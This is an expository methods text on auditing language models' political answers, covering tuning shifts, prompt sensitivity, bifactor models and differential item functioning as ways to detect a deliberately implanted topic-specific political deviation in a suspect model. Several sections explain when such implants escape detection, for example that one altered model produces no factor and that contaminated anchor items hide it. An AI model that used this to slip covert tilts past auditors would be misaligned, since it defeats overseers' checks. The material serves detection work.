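Tuning shifts a model's political answers more on some topics than on others. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to the base and tuned versions of two Llama 3 models. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, a popular online test that runs from -10 to 10, the larger model moved from -0.49 to -4.24 and the smaller from -0.62 to -0.99. On the social axis, both became less libertarian. On a different questionnaire, both moved strongly towards economic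 equality. These are single measurements of two models, but they suggest that tuning produces a broad lean that is uneven across topics, and the pattern may vary with the model and the questionnaire.

If most developers tune their models in similar ways, the resulting tilt will be similar too. It will then show up mainly in the models' average and only weakly in the differences between them.

### Wording, language and format

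Estimates of how much the prompt matters range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending largely on how much the researchers varied it. At the low end, Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models the same questionnaires with ten different introductions. The model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, depending on the axis, and the introduction for 0.4% to 1.7%. But the introductions were near-synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". Also, if an introduction pushed some models left and others right, that effect would be counted in the remaining 1.5% to 8%, along with random variation, and not in the prompt's share.

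Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, and also varied the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the options and other details. Testing every combination would have taken far too long, so they sampled 300 for each condition. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. They do not report how much of the variance comes from the model and how much from the prompt. As a rough comparison, the average economic positions of the 26 models in the main audit by Sakhawat and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so changing the language can move a model by around half of a typical difference between models.

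The differences between languages looked more like measurement error than a reflection of different political cultures. When Debevc and colleagues told a model to answer as a left-wing libertarian, for example, it ended up in roughly the right region in every language. The shifts also did not follow any simple division between widely and less widely used languages. An evaluator who tests a suspect model in one language and compares it with models tested in another could still mistake such a shift for a disposition.

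A test's format can make a model appear politically tilted when it is not. Debevc and colleagues worked out the Political Compass's scoring rules and calculated that a model that always picks the first option, "Strongly Disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian. They removed this effect by averaging results across all four combinations of original and reversed options and answer labels. With this method, a model that ignores the content scores at the centre. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, scored there, and its individual answers were left-leaning exactly as often as chance would predict. In the 27-billion-parameter version, 71% of answers on economic items were left-leaning.

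Asking for free text instead of a fixed option also changes the results. Debevc and colleagues found that letting a model write an answer before choosing an option systematically altered its position. Faulborn and colleagues found that requiring a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores far more than rephrasing the request. Even free-text answers can depend on how a statement is framed. In their tests, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Whether GPT-3.5 appears to deviate on welfare therefore depends on which of these statements the questionnaire includes.

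Aldahoul and colleagues checked their own survey results by rewording the instruction to answer as a voter. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every version, kappa averaged 0.77 for different wordings of the instruction, 0.72 without any role, and 0.62 when they told the model to answer as a language model. (Several models mostly refused in that last condition.)

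The study treats its results as essentially unaffected by wording, which is reasonable for overall scores but less so for single topics. If a model supports about half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.77 means that it changed about 12% of its answers, or roughly one on a topic with eight questions. Scoring whole axes hides the same problem in the studies of the Political Compass. If wording affects each item independently, the average of five items is about three times as noisy as the average of the 43 items on the Compass's social axis.

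### What an implant would have to stand out against

The issue scores also allow a rough test of how much of the difference between ordinary models is general. Once each issue's average is subtracted from the 39 models' scores, differences between the models' own averages over the eight issues account for about 13% of the remaining variance. If the models had no general differences and varied independently on each issue, the figure would still be about 12.5%, or one eighth. Leaving out GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, which have the most extreme scores, raises the observed figure only to about 17%.

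The models share a leftward tilt on these questions but barely differ in its strength. Other questionnaires do reveal broad differences. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' economic scores on three questionnaires correlated at about 0.9, so some models are reliably further left on economics than others. The voter survey may miss this because it offers only two answers to each question, and when nearly every model picks the same answer, the results don't show which models lean further.

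A model's position on an issue typically differs by 0.37 from what its own average and the issue's average would predict, which is more than a third of the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. This figure overstates the true topic deviations because it includes quirks of single questions and the effects of one particular wording. An evaluator using this survey would still face this much background variation.

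The same implant could stand out on one topic but not on another, because the usual political tilt of language models varies by topic. Suppose an implant moved an otherwise average model 0.7 to the right. On healthcare, where the average score is -0.21, the model would score 0.49, level with the most conservative of the 39 models. On police, where the average is 0.09, it would score 0.79, and five ordinary models are further right than that.

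Asking new questions about the same topic removes some false alarms. When Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2024 survey, Falcon 3's abortion score fell from 1.23 in 2022 to 0.50, and GLM 5 Turbo's fell from 1.26 to 0.08. Their 2022 scores probably depended heavily on the particular questions asked. By contrast, the five models that were to the right of strong Republicans on gun control in 2022 (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 3, Grok 4, Phi 4 and Phi 3.5 MoE) all scored 0.99 or higher again in 2024, when the scores combined gun control with policing.

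These five models come from three developers, who are unlikely to have secretly trained them all the same way on guns. An ordinary model can evidently have a large deviation on one topic that persists across surveys, so finding such a deviation is not enough to show that somebody trained it in deliberately.

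## The bifactor model and what its factors mean

Ordinary models have stable deviations of their own, so an evaluator needs to know how much of the variation in models' answers is general across topics and how much is specific to one topic. The bifactor model estimates both from the correlations between answers. Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford introduced it in 1937 to separate general intelligence from narrower abilities. Psychologists seldom used it for the next seventy years, according to *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* (Eid, Krumm and colleagues, 2018), but it has since become a standard tool.

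### The equation

For respondent i answering item j on topic k, the model is

Y*_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j δ_ik + e_ij

As before, Y* is the continuous quantity underlying an answer, here with each item's average subtracted. The *general factor* θ is the respondent's general tilt, and every item loads on it with loading λ_j (lambda). The *specific factor* δ_ik is the respondent's deviation on topic k, and only that topic's items load on it with loading γ_j (gamma). The remainder e_ij contains everything peculiar to one item: a stable quirk, the effect of its wording, and run-to-run noise.

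The model assumes that the general factor, the specific factors and the remainders are all uncorrelated with one another. For the factors, this is called the orthogonality constraint. If every factor and every item has a variance of 1, then:

- the variance of item j is λ_j² + γ_j² plus the variance of e_ij
- the correlation between items j and m on different topics is λ_j λ_m
- the correlation between items j and m on the same topic is λ_j λ_m + γ_j γ_m

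If every item on the 40-item questionnaire has a general loading of 0.6 and a specific loading of 0.3, items on different topics correlate at 0.36 and items on the same topic at 0.45. That difference of 0.09 is the only evidence for specific factors.

A model is *identified* when only one set of parameter values can produce a given set of correlations. With three or more topics, the correlations between topics determine the general loadings. The extra correlation within each topic determines its specific loadings if the topic has at least three items. With two items, the data determine only the product of the two specific loadings, so researchers usually set them equal. The direction of each factor is arbitrary, so the evaluator has to define higher values as more liberal.

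Identification depends heavily on orthogonality. If the specific factors could correlate with one another, each row of this table would produce exactly the same correlations of 0.36 and 0.45:

| Correlation between specific factors | General loading | Specific loading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 |

Setting the correlation to zero attributes everything the topics have in common to the general factor. This is a modeling choice that no amount of data could test in this example. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) gives conditions under which a model with correlated specific factors has a unique solution. One condition is that, in any topic with three or more items, no two items have the same ratio of general to specific loading. Real items will differ somewhat in this ratio, but if they differ only a little, the estimates will be imprecise.

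### Three other ways to arrange the factors

The *correlated-factor model* has one factor per topic and lets these factors correlate. It has no general factor, so an evaluator has to infer a general tilt from the correlations. In the worked example (last row of the table), each item loads 0.67 on its topic's factor, and the factors correlate at 0.80.

In a *higher-order model*, the general factor influences answers only through the topic factors. An item's general loading is its loading on the topic factor multiplied by that topic's loading on the general factor (0.67 × 0.89 = 0.60 in the example). All items on a topic therefore have the same ratio of general to specific loading. The bifactor model drops this restriction, so one question about guns could follow the general tilt closely while another mostly reflects views on guns in particular.

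This freedom requires more parameters. For 40 items on eight topics, the higher-order model has 48 loadings, the correlated-factor model has 40 loadings and 28 correlations, and the bifactor model has 80 loadings. When every item has the same loadings, as in the example, all three models imply the same correlations, so tests of fit cannot distinguish them.

In *Anomalous Results in G-Factor Models*, Eid, Geiser and colleagues (2017) examined why bifactor analyses often give strange results, such as specific factors that vanish or loadings that follow no sensible pattern. They argue that researchers should expect these results because the model suits a two-stage sampling process, in which both the topics and the respondents are drawn at random from a larger population. Few studies sample this way. Political questionnaires don't, because their designers choose topics such as healthcare, guns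 and abortion for their importance in current politics.

Eid and his co-workers proposed one alternative, the *bifactor S-1 model*, which removes one specific factor. The topic without a specific factor becomes the reference, and the general factor represents whatever that topic's items measure. The remaining specific factors describe what the reference topic does not predict, and they may correlate. With economic policy as the reference, a conservative deviation on immigration means that a language model is more conservative on immigration than its economic answers predict. The drawback is that the results depend on the choice of reference. If economics is the reference, a language model with an implant on economics would look normal on economics and deviant on every other topic.

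Researchers face a further problem when they try to explain the factors with outside information. Eid, Krumm and colleagues had scores on tests of three mental abilities from 219 people, along with their school grades in mathematics and English. They fitted a bifactor model with equal loadings to find out whether general or specific ability predicted the grades. When they allowed only the general factor to correlate with grades, its correlation with mathematics was 0.57. When they allowed only the specific factors to correlate with grades, the correlations with mathematics ranged from 0.45 to 0.57. Both versions fitted very well, but they supported opposite conclusions about which kind of ability predicted the grades.

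An evaluator comparing two groups of language models could face the same problem. Suppose one group is more conservative on immigration and the groups answer alike on the other seven topics. This could be a single deviation on immigration, or a more conservative general tilt that liberal deviations cancel out on the other seven topics. The single deviation is the more natural reading, but with equal loadings both fit the bifactor equation equally well, so the evaluator has to add an assumption, such as sparsity, to choose between them.

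### What the loadings imply for measurement

Three indices summarize how much of a questionnaire is general. *Explained common variance* is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain together:

ECV = Σλ_j² / (Σλ_j² + Σγ_j²)

In the worked example this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80.

*Omega hierarchical* (ω_h) concerns the total score. It is the share of the total's variance that comes from the general factor:

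ω_h = (Σλ_j)² / variance of the total score

The general loadings add up to 24, so the general factor contributes 24² = 576 to the variance of the total score. Each topic's specific loadings add up to 1.5, so the eight topics contribute 8 × 1.5² = 18. The remainders contribute 40 × 0.55 = 22. So ω_h is 576/616, or about 0.94. The general factor dominates because its effects accumulate over all 40 items, whereas deviations on different topics partly cancel.

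A related index, omega total, also counts variance from the specific factors as reliable, and here it is 594/616, or 0.96. Comparing the two omegas shows how much of the reliable variance in a total score is general, which here is 97%. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025) makes the same comparison in a study of university physics departments.

The subscale version, ω_hs, is the share of variance in one topic's score that comes from that topic's specific factor. For a five-item topic it is 1.5² / (3² + 1.5² + 5 × 0.55) = 2.25/14, or about 0.16. Most of the variance in a raw topic score comes from the general tilt. Adding more items would raise ω_hs only slightly, toward a limit of 0.09/0.45 = 0.20.

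Subtracting the general tilt first gives a better measure of the deviation. If the evaluator knew a model's tilt exactly, the rest of its five-item score would measure the deviation with a reliability of 2.25 / (2.25 + 2.75) = 0.45. The overall tilt is easy to measure with this questionnaire, but measuring a topic deviation with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 25 items on the topic.

These results follow from the assumed loadings, and reversing the loadings changes them completely:

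| | General 0.6, specific 0.3 | General 0.3, specific 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained common variance | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ω_h, 40-item total | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ω_hs, five-item topic score | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Reliability of a five-item deviation, tilt known | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The right-hand column probably describes American citizens better than the left. Lauderdale and colleagues attributed 14% of the variation in citizens' answers to ideology and 42% to stable deviations from it, which correspond to loadings of 0.37 and 0.65. The 42% is an upper limit on a specific factor's share because it includes reactions to single questions. If the right-hand column also describes language models better, topic deviations would be easier to measure, but large ones would be common.

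### Why one implanted model creates no factor

A factor describes how respondents differ from one another. A leftward tilt that every model in a panel shared equally would appear only in the items' averages, which the equation subtracts. A model that scores zero on θ is therefore average for its panel, but not necessarily neutral.

For the same reason, an implant in one model does not create a factor for its topic. Suppose an implant shifts one model's answers on all five items of a topic by s standard deviations. In a panel of N models, this adds s²(N − 1)/N² on average to the covariance between any two of those items. A shift of 2 standard deviations adds 4 × 49/2,500 = 0.078 in a panel of 50 models, and 0.008 in a panel of 500.

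Both figures are smaller than the sampling error of a single correlation. For items that correlate at 0.45, the standard error is about 0.11 with 50 models and 0.04 with 500. The correlation itself changes even less, because the odd model also raises the variance of each item. Among 50 models, the correlation rises only from 0.45 to about 0.49. Averaging over the topic's ten pairs of items lowers the standard error only to about 0.07. A researcher looking for an extra factor would almost certainly miss the implant, even if it was obvious in that one model's answers.

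A larger group of altered models could produce a specific factor. AuditBench, for example, has 56 models, four with each hidden behaviour. If an evaluator used all 56 as a panel, and one behaviour shifted five items by 2 standard deviations, the covariances between those items would rise by about 0.27. That could well be enough to produce a specific factor, but the factor would exist because of how the researchers built the collection.

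In the bifactor model, an implant belongs in a respondent's score. If ordinary models differ on the topic, the altered model should have an extreme δ. If they hardly differ, the topic's specific loadings will be close to zero, and the implant will appear as a run of large residuals on related items. An evaluator can look for either pattern by estimating the loadings from other models and holding them fixed when scoring the suspect model.

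Even a strong general factor need not have a single cause. Van Bork and colleagues (2017) argue that the correlations between symptoms of mental illness, which many researchers explain with a general factor, might not come from factors at all. Correlations among language models' answers could also have many other explanations. For example, two models may agree on taxes and abortion because one learned from the other's output, or because both companies bought similar training data. Strauss and Preacher also show that ignoring clusters among respondents can be enough to produce a bifactor pattern.

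### Good fit as evidence

Researchers often prefer the bifactor model because it fits their data better than other models. Psychologists disagree about how strongly better fit supports the model. The dispute grew out of research on the "p-factor", a supposed general tendency towards mental illness. *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of studies of the p-factor appeared within a decade, and that most relied on the good fit of a bifactor model.

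Wes Bonifay and Li Cai had given a reason for doubt in 2017. They generated 1,000 random datasets, spread evenly over all possible data patterns, and fitted five statistical models to each. Four, including the bifactor model, had the same number of free parameters, and the fifth, a one-dimensional model, had one more. The bifactor model and an exploratory factor model tended to fit almost anything, while the one-dimensional model rarely fitted well, despite its extra parameter. Bonifay and Cai concluded that a model's flexibility, which psychologists call *fitting propensity*, depends on how its parameters are arranged as well as on how many it has.

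*Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019), a simulation study by Ashley Greene and colleagues, compared the models on data generated from known structures. When the true structure consisted only of correlated factors, the usual fit indices tended to favour the correlated-factor model, which has fewer parameters. When the researchers added small complications that neither model included, of the kind real data probably contain, the bifactor model fitted better, although the correlated-factor model was still substantively right.

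In 2022, Bader and Moshagen argued that the indices had worked as intended because they selected the model closest to the data. In a separate study, they fitted common factor models to three million random covariance matrices and found, as Bonifay and colleagues report, that differences in flexibility came mostly from the number of parameters. Since some standard indices already penalize extra parameters, Bader and Moshagen considered it fair to compare the bifactor model with its usual competitors.

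Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality in Quantitative Psychopathology*, replied that a statistical model can fit data closely without describing the structure that generated them. They were concerned more with what researchers infer from fit indices than with how the indices are calculated. They described influential studies in which some symptoms loaded almost perfectly on the general factor. This left nothing for those symptoms' specific factor to explain, so the "general" factor in effect measured distress or disordered thought. In political data, a general factor could likewise mostly reflect views on abortion if language models differed most on that topic.

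A truly general factor should stay much the same whichever items the researcher includes, and Greene and colleagues recommend checking this. Watts and colleagues did so for the p-factor by dropping one of 15 indicators at a time. The resulting general factors had correlations ranging from -0.9 to 0.9. The check would suit language models well, since an evaluator could drop one political topic at a time and see whether the models keep roughly the same order on θ.

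The 2025 reassessment was meant to separate the effects of form and parameter count. Bonifay and colleagues generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables, and compared only models with equal numbers of parameters. They counted how often each model's misfit fell below a fixed threshold:

| Comparison | Share of random matrices below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Bifactor with 3, 4 or 5 specific factors | 41.7%, 35.0%, 29.6% |
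| Exploratory two-factor model; bifactor | 43.5%; 31.4% |
| Correlated factors; bifactor S-1 | roughly a quarter each |

Bifactor models with fewer specific factors fitted better because their factors covered more pairs of items. Three specific factors covered 35 of the 120 pairs, and five covered only 18. The same would happen on the 40-item questionnaire, where eight topics of five items cover 80 of the 780 pairs and four broad topics of ten would cover 180. Merging topics might therefore improve the fit even if the broader topics were meaningless.

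Bonifay and colleagues also criticize Bader and Moshagen's methods. The study included only positive correlations and discarded every matrix on which any model failed to converge, which was 78% of the matrices in the 30-variable condition. Above all, it compared models with different numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of form.

The reassessment also has limits. Many of its random matrices do not resemble data from any real questionnaire. It also did not compare an ordinary bifactor model with a correlated-factor model, which is the choice most researchers face. The closest comparison it made, with the S-1 version, was close to a tie. The reassessment shows that form matters, but not how much of the bifactor model's advantage in published research comes from its form and how much from its extra loadings.

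An evaluator of language models shouldn't accept a general tilt or a set of topic factors just because a bifactor model fits. Harder tests are to predict answers that were not used to fit it, and to shuffle the topic labels to see whether they matter, as Gerrish and Blei did with bills in Congress.

### Bifactor models of language models

Most factor analyses of language models concern ability. In the best-known early example, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 12 test scores for each of 591 models. They expected a higher-order structure with four topic-like abilities: reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. That structure failed because it produced negative variances. One-factor and two-factor models fitted poorly, so they settled on a bifactor model with a single specific factor, for knowledge and reading combined.

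The general factor explained 65.6% of the total variance in scores, and ω_h was 0.94. Because the percentage is a share of total variance, it is not comparable with the explained common variance of 0.80 in the worked example. Models that do well on one test evidently tend to do well on the others. The arrangement of factors is less certain, since Ilić and Gignac reached it after several failed attempts. They also had to allow extra correlation within three pairs of tests, one of which they added only after seeing it recommended in the fitting program's output. Even then, one of their four fit indices missed the cutoff they had set.

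Other studies of ability have found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors among 29 models, though the fit was below the usual standard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The analyses used different tests and models, so their results don't contradict one another, but they show that the factor structure depends on what researchers include.

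*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It uses answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, and fits six structures to repeated samples of the questions. In the table, RMSEA measures misfit, and 0 is a perfect fit. AUC measures how well a structure predicted held-out answers. It is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

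| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure that fit best was among the worst at predicting held-out answers, which supports the warnings about relying on fit. The ordinary bifactor model fit and predicted well. But a model with separate, uncorrelated factors predicted just as well, so prediction alone does not show that a general factor is needed.

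Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again, and the more flexible structures could still fit well. The researchers conclude that benchmark labels explain only part of what questions have in common beyond general ability. Political topic labels might have the same problem. For example, a questionnaire may have a heading for "crime", but models may differ on any question that mentions the police, including questions filed under budgets or race.

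One of their results shows that specific factors can detect the effects of narrow training when many models share it. Models listed as using a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the specific factor for following instructions but 0.22 lower on the general factor. They also scored 1.03 lower on the specific factor for a benchmark of "soft" reasoning. One kind of training therefore moved two factors in opposite directions, although the bifactor model treats them as uncorrelated. If political training does the same, for instance by shifting models right on immigration and left on healthcare, the orthogonality constraint will misrepresent it.

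The other kind of study asks models to imitate human survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them complete four workplace questionnaires as those employees. The factors therefore describe differences between characters played by a model. On all four questionnaires, the general factor's explained common variance was higher in the models' answers than in the real employees' answers, by 0.08 to 0.12 on average. The models tended to portray a hardworking character as good at everything.

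Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model settles on one overall impression of a character, or reuses the same point on the answer scale for similar-sounding statements. They tested neither explanation directly. The models answered all 68 items in one reply, so each answer could also influence the ones after it. An evaluator who collected political answers this way might overestimate the general tilt and therefore miss deviations on particular topics. Asking each item in a separate conversation would at least prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones.

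No study appears to have fitted a bifactor model to language models' own political answers. Aldahoul and colleagues came closest, but their principal component and item response model each have only one dimension. Debevc and colleagues report a "factor sensitivity analysis" of the Political Compass, but their factors are features of the prompt, such as its language and the order of the options, not latent traits.

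The strong general factor in models' abilities is a poor guide to what a study of their political leanings would find. Models on public leaderboards range from very weak to very capable, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general ability. Nothing comparable to size is known to make models differ widely in their political leanings.

In the issue scores from Aldahoul and colleagues, general differences accounted for only about 13% of the variation among language models. As a rough comparison, that share would be about 69% with general loadings of 0.6 and specific loadings of 0.3, and about 27% with the loadings reversed. A bifactor model fitted to a similar survey would probably show a weak general factor, with most of the differences between language models tied to topics and single items.

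## Differential item functioning between models

A bifactor model is estimated from the correlations between items across many respondents, and one altered language model barely changes them. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares two groups directly, such as two developers' models. If runs can count as respondents, the groups could also be repeated runs of a suspect model and of its predecessor. An item shows DIF when members of the two groups with the same position on the latent trait answer it differently.

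### Differences in the trait and differences in an item

An item is free of DIF if its item response curve is the same in both groups, meaning that the probability of a liberal answer depends on θ in the same way. The groups may still differ in θ, a difference psychologists call *impact*. Wallin and Huang (2026) organize their review of the field, *Differential Item Functioning*, around separating impact from DIF.

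Suppose a group of older models is at θ = 0 and a group of newer ones is at θ = 1. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, the older models give the liberal answer 50% of the time and the newer ones 73%, a gap that is entirely impact. On a second item, both groups give the liberal answer 50% of the time. This item has DIF, because the newer models would give the liberal answer 73% of the time if the item worked for them as it does for the older ones.

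Raw score gaps can therefore be large without any DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no item showed DIF once the researchers compared models of similar overall refusal ability. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers in Chinese and English item by item. It does not call the differences DIF because it did not adjust them for a latent trait.

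DIF can be uniform or non-uniform, and the difference is easiest to see in log odds. The log odds of a liberal answer are ln(P/(1 − P)), measured in *logits*, and on this scale the item response curve is a straight line, a(θ − b). In *uniform DIF*, an item has the same a in both groups but a different b, so the two lines are parallel and the gap between them is the same at every θ. In *non-uniform DIF*, a differs between the groups, so the gap changes with θ.

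An implant that pushed all answers about guns to the right by the same number of logits would produce uniform DIF. Training that made models answer gun questions even-handedly, whatever their politics, would produce non-uniform DIF. Suppose it lowered the slope a from 1 to 0.2, with b = 0. A model at θ = 1.39 would then give the liberal answer 57% of the time rather than 80%, and a model at θ = -1.39 would give it 43% of the time rather than 20%. To detect this, an evaluator needs respondents at several values of θ in each group. With only one model per group, there is one point on each line, and the evaluator can't tell whether the slopes differ.

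### Four ways to test an item

The Mantel-Haenszel method needs no model of the latent trait. The evaluator sorts respondents into bands by total score, then compares the two groups' answers to one item within each band. The invented counts below are for a question about immigration.

| Total score | Older models: liberal, conservative | Newer models: liberal, conservative | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
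| Low | 20, 20 | 2, 8 | 4 |
| Middle | 20, 10 | 10, 20 | 4 |
| High | 8, 2 | 20, 20 | 4 |
| All bands | 48, 32 | 32, 48 | 2.25 |

In the low band, the odds of a liberal answer are 20/20 = 1 for the older models and 2/8 = 0.25 for the newer ones, which gives an odds ratio of 4. To combine the bands, the method calculates

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

where A and B are the older models' liberal and conservative answers in a band, C and D are the newer models' liberal and conservative answers, and N is the number of respondents in the band. This gives (3.2 + 6.67 + 3.2) / (0.8 + 1.67 + 0.8) = 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The ratio without bands is only 2.25, because the newer models are more liberal overall, which hides part of their conservative departure on this item.

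The method works best for uniform DIF. If newer models were more liberal than older ones in the low band and more conservative in the high band, the differences could cancel and leave a ratio near 1. The total score is also an imperfect substitute for θ. It contains all the information that the answers give about θ only when all items have the same discrimination. Otherwise, impact can be mistaken for DIF.

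Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It models the log odds of a liberal answer as

β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

where S is the respondent's total score and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. A nonzero β₂ with β₃ at zero indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. With the three bands in the table coded 0, 1 and 2, the equation fits the counts exactly, with β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.69, β₂ = -1.39 and β₃ = 0. The group effect of -1.39 is the natural logarithm of 1/4, so it agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel ratio.

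The likelihood-ratio test from item response theory replaces the total score with an estimate of θ. The evaluator fits the model to both groups twice, first with the studied item's a and b equal across groups, then with both free to differ. In both fits, a set of *anchor items*, which the evaluator assumes work alike in both groups, keeps the groups on a common scale. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fits, so a rise from -4,210 to -4,205 gives a statistic of 10. The second fit has two extra parameters, so a statistic at least that large would occur about 0.7% of the time if the item had no DIF.

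Testing 40 items one at a time at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if none had DIF. To guard against this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged an item in the real data only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of those maxima.

Penalised methods estimate all the items' shifts together. In the simplest version, the evaluator minimizes

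-ln L + λΣ|d_j|

where L is the likelihood and d_j is the shift of item j between the groups, in logits. With a large λ, every shift is exactly zero. As λ falls, the items with the strongest evidence of a shift become nonzero first. Gerrish and Blei's Laplace prior for members of Congress expressed the same preference for a few large departures. The simplest version covers only uniform DIF, and finding the non-uniform kind requires a second penalty on differences in discrimination.

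Schauberger and Mair (2020) extended penalised DIF detection to ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and to several grouping variables at once. For language models, these variables might be a model's developer, size and country of origin. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite this work and name DIF detection between model families as an advantage of item response theory. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two models and scored their responses to 105 political statements, but their main results include no DIF test. Nobody appears to have published a DIF test of language models' political answers.

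### Why a uniform shift looks like a general tilt

The item response curve depends on θ and b only through a(θ - b). If an evaluator adds the same number c to every respondent's θ and every item's b in one group, then

a((θ + c) - (b + c)) = a(θ - b)

and no probability changes. Suppose a new model is more liberal than its predecessor by 0.5 logits on every item, and all discriminations are 1. Its θ may have risen by 0.5, or every item's b may have fallen by 0.5 for this model. Both descriptions predict identical answers, and collecting more answers to the same items would not help to choose between them.

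The data show how items have moved relative to one another. If one item shifted by 0.5 logits and another by 2.5, their shifts differ by two logits wherever the evaluator puts the zero point. But which item departed from the general tilt depends on the zero point, and every DIF method needs an assumption to fix it.

A change of c in the general tilt moves an item's log odds by a × c, where a is the item's discrimination. A change of 0.5 should therefore move an item with a = 1 by 0.5 logits and a more political item with a = 2 by 1 logit. If both moved by 0.5 logits, at least one would have DIF despite the equal raw shifts.

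### A suspect model and its predecessor

Suppose an evaluator compares a suspect model with its predecessor on the 40-item questionnaire, where every item has a discrimination of 1. In the suspect model, 35 items have shifted by 0.5 logits in the liberal direction, and the five items on one topic have shifted by 2.5. If the predecessor gave the liberal answer to an item half the time, the suspect model gives it 62% of the time after the smaller shift and 92% after the larger one.

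The evaluator has to decide how much of this is general tilt. The table shows three choices that fit the answers equally well.

| General shift | Left over on the 35 items | Left over on the five items | Sum of absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the median | 0 | +2 | 10 |
| 0.75, the mean | -0.25 | +1.75 | 17.5 |
| 2.5, the shift of the five items | -2 | 0 | 70 |

Using the mean assumes that the deviations add up to zero. This spreads the five items' shift across the questionnaire, so the model appears to have a stronger tilt than it does, and 35 unaltered items appear to have small conservative deviations. The median isolates the five altered items. It also minimises the sum of absolute deviations, so a penalty on absolute shifts favours it.

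The median estimates the general shift correctly only while altered items are in the minority. Suppose 25 of the 40 items cover the altered topic and shift by 2.5, while the other 15 shift by 0.5. An evaluator who used the median, now 2.5, would conclude that the model had moved sharply left in general, and would flag the 15 unaltered items for conservative deviations of two logits. The sum of absolute deviations would also favor this conclusion, since it is 30 for a general shift of 2.5 and 50 for a general shift of 0.5.

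When items differ in discrimination, a minority of them can mislead the evaluator. Wallin and Huang show that the best choice is then a median weighted by each item's discrimination. Fifteen altered items with a discrimination of 2 would have a total weight of 30 and outweigh 25 clean items with a discrimination of 1.

Existing benchmarks can be just as lopsided. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. A model that is better at law can therefore get a higher overall score even if it is much worse at chemistry. An evaluator could reduce this problem in a political questionnaire by taking the median shift within each topic and then the median across topics. If the median shift were 0.5 in seven topics and 2.5 in the altered one, the result would be 0.5 however many items the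 altered topic had.

Real updates would rarely move 35 items by the same amount. In tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, ordinary instruction tuning shifted models unevenly across topics. A DIF analysis of two versions of a model would show which items moved more than the rest, but ordinary tuning, rather than an implant, might have caused some of those differences.

### Anchors and purification

An evaluator can name anchor items in advance instead of relying on the median. When discriminations are equal, a single correct anchor fixes the zero point. In the example, any of the 35 ordinary items would work. Anchoring on one of the five altered items would give the result in the last row of the table, with two-logit deviations on every ordinary item. If the anchor set contained all five altered items and five ordinary ones, the general shift would be estimated at roughly 1.5, and all 40 items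 would appear to deviate by about a logit.

Longer anchor sets measure the general shift more precisely but are more likely to include an altered item. Good anchors have to be political questions, on topics that the evaluator has some reason to think are unaffected. Questions about jigsaw puzzles seem unlikely to have been altered, but they make poor anchors because their discriminations are close to zero, so even a large change in the general tilt would barely affect the answers.

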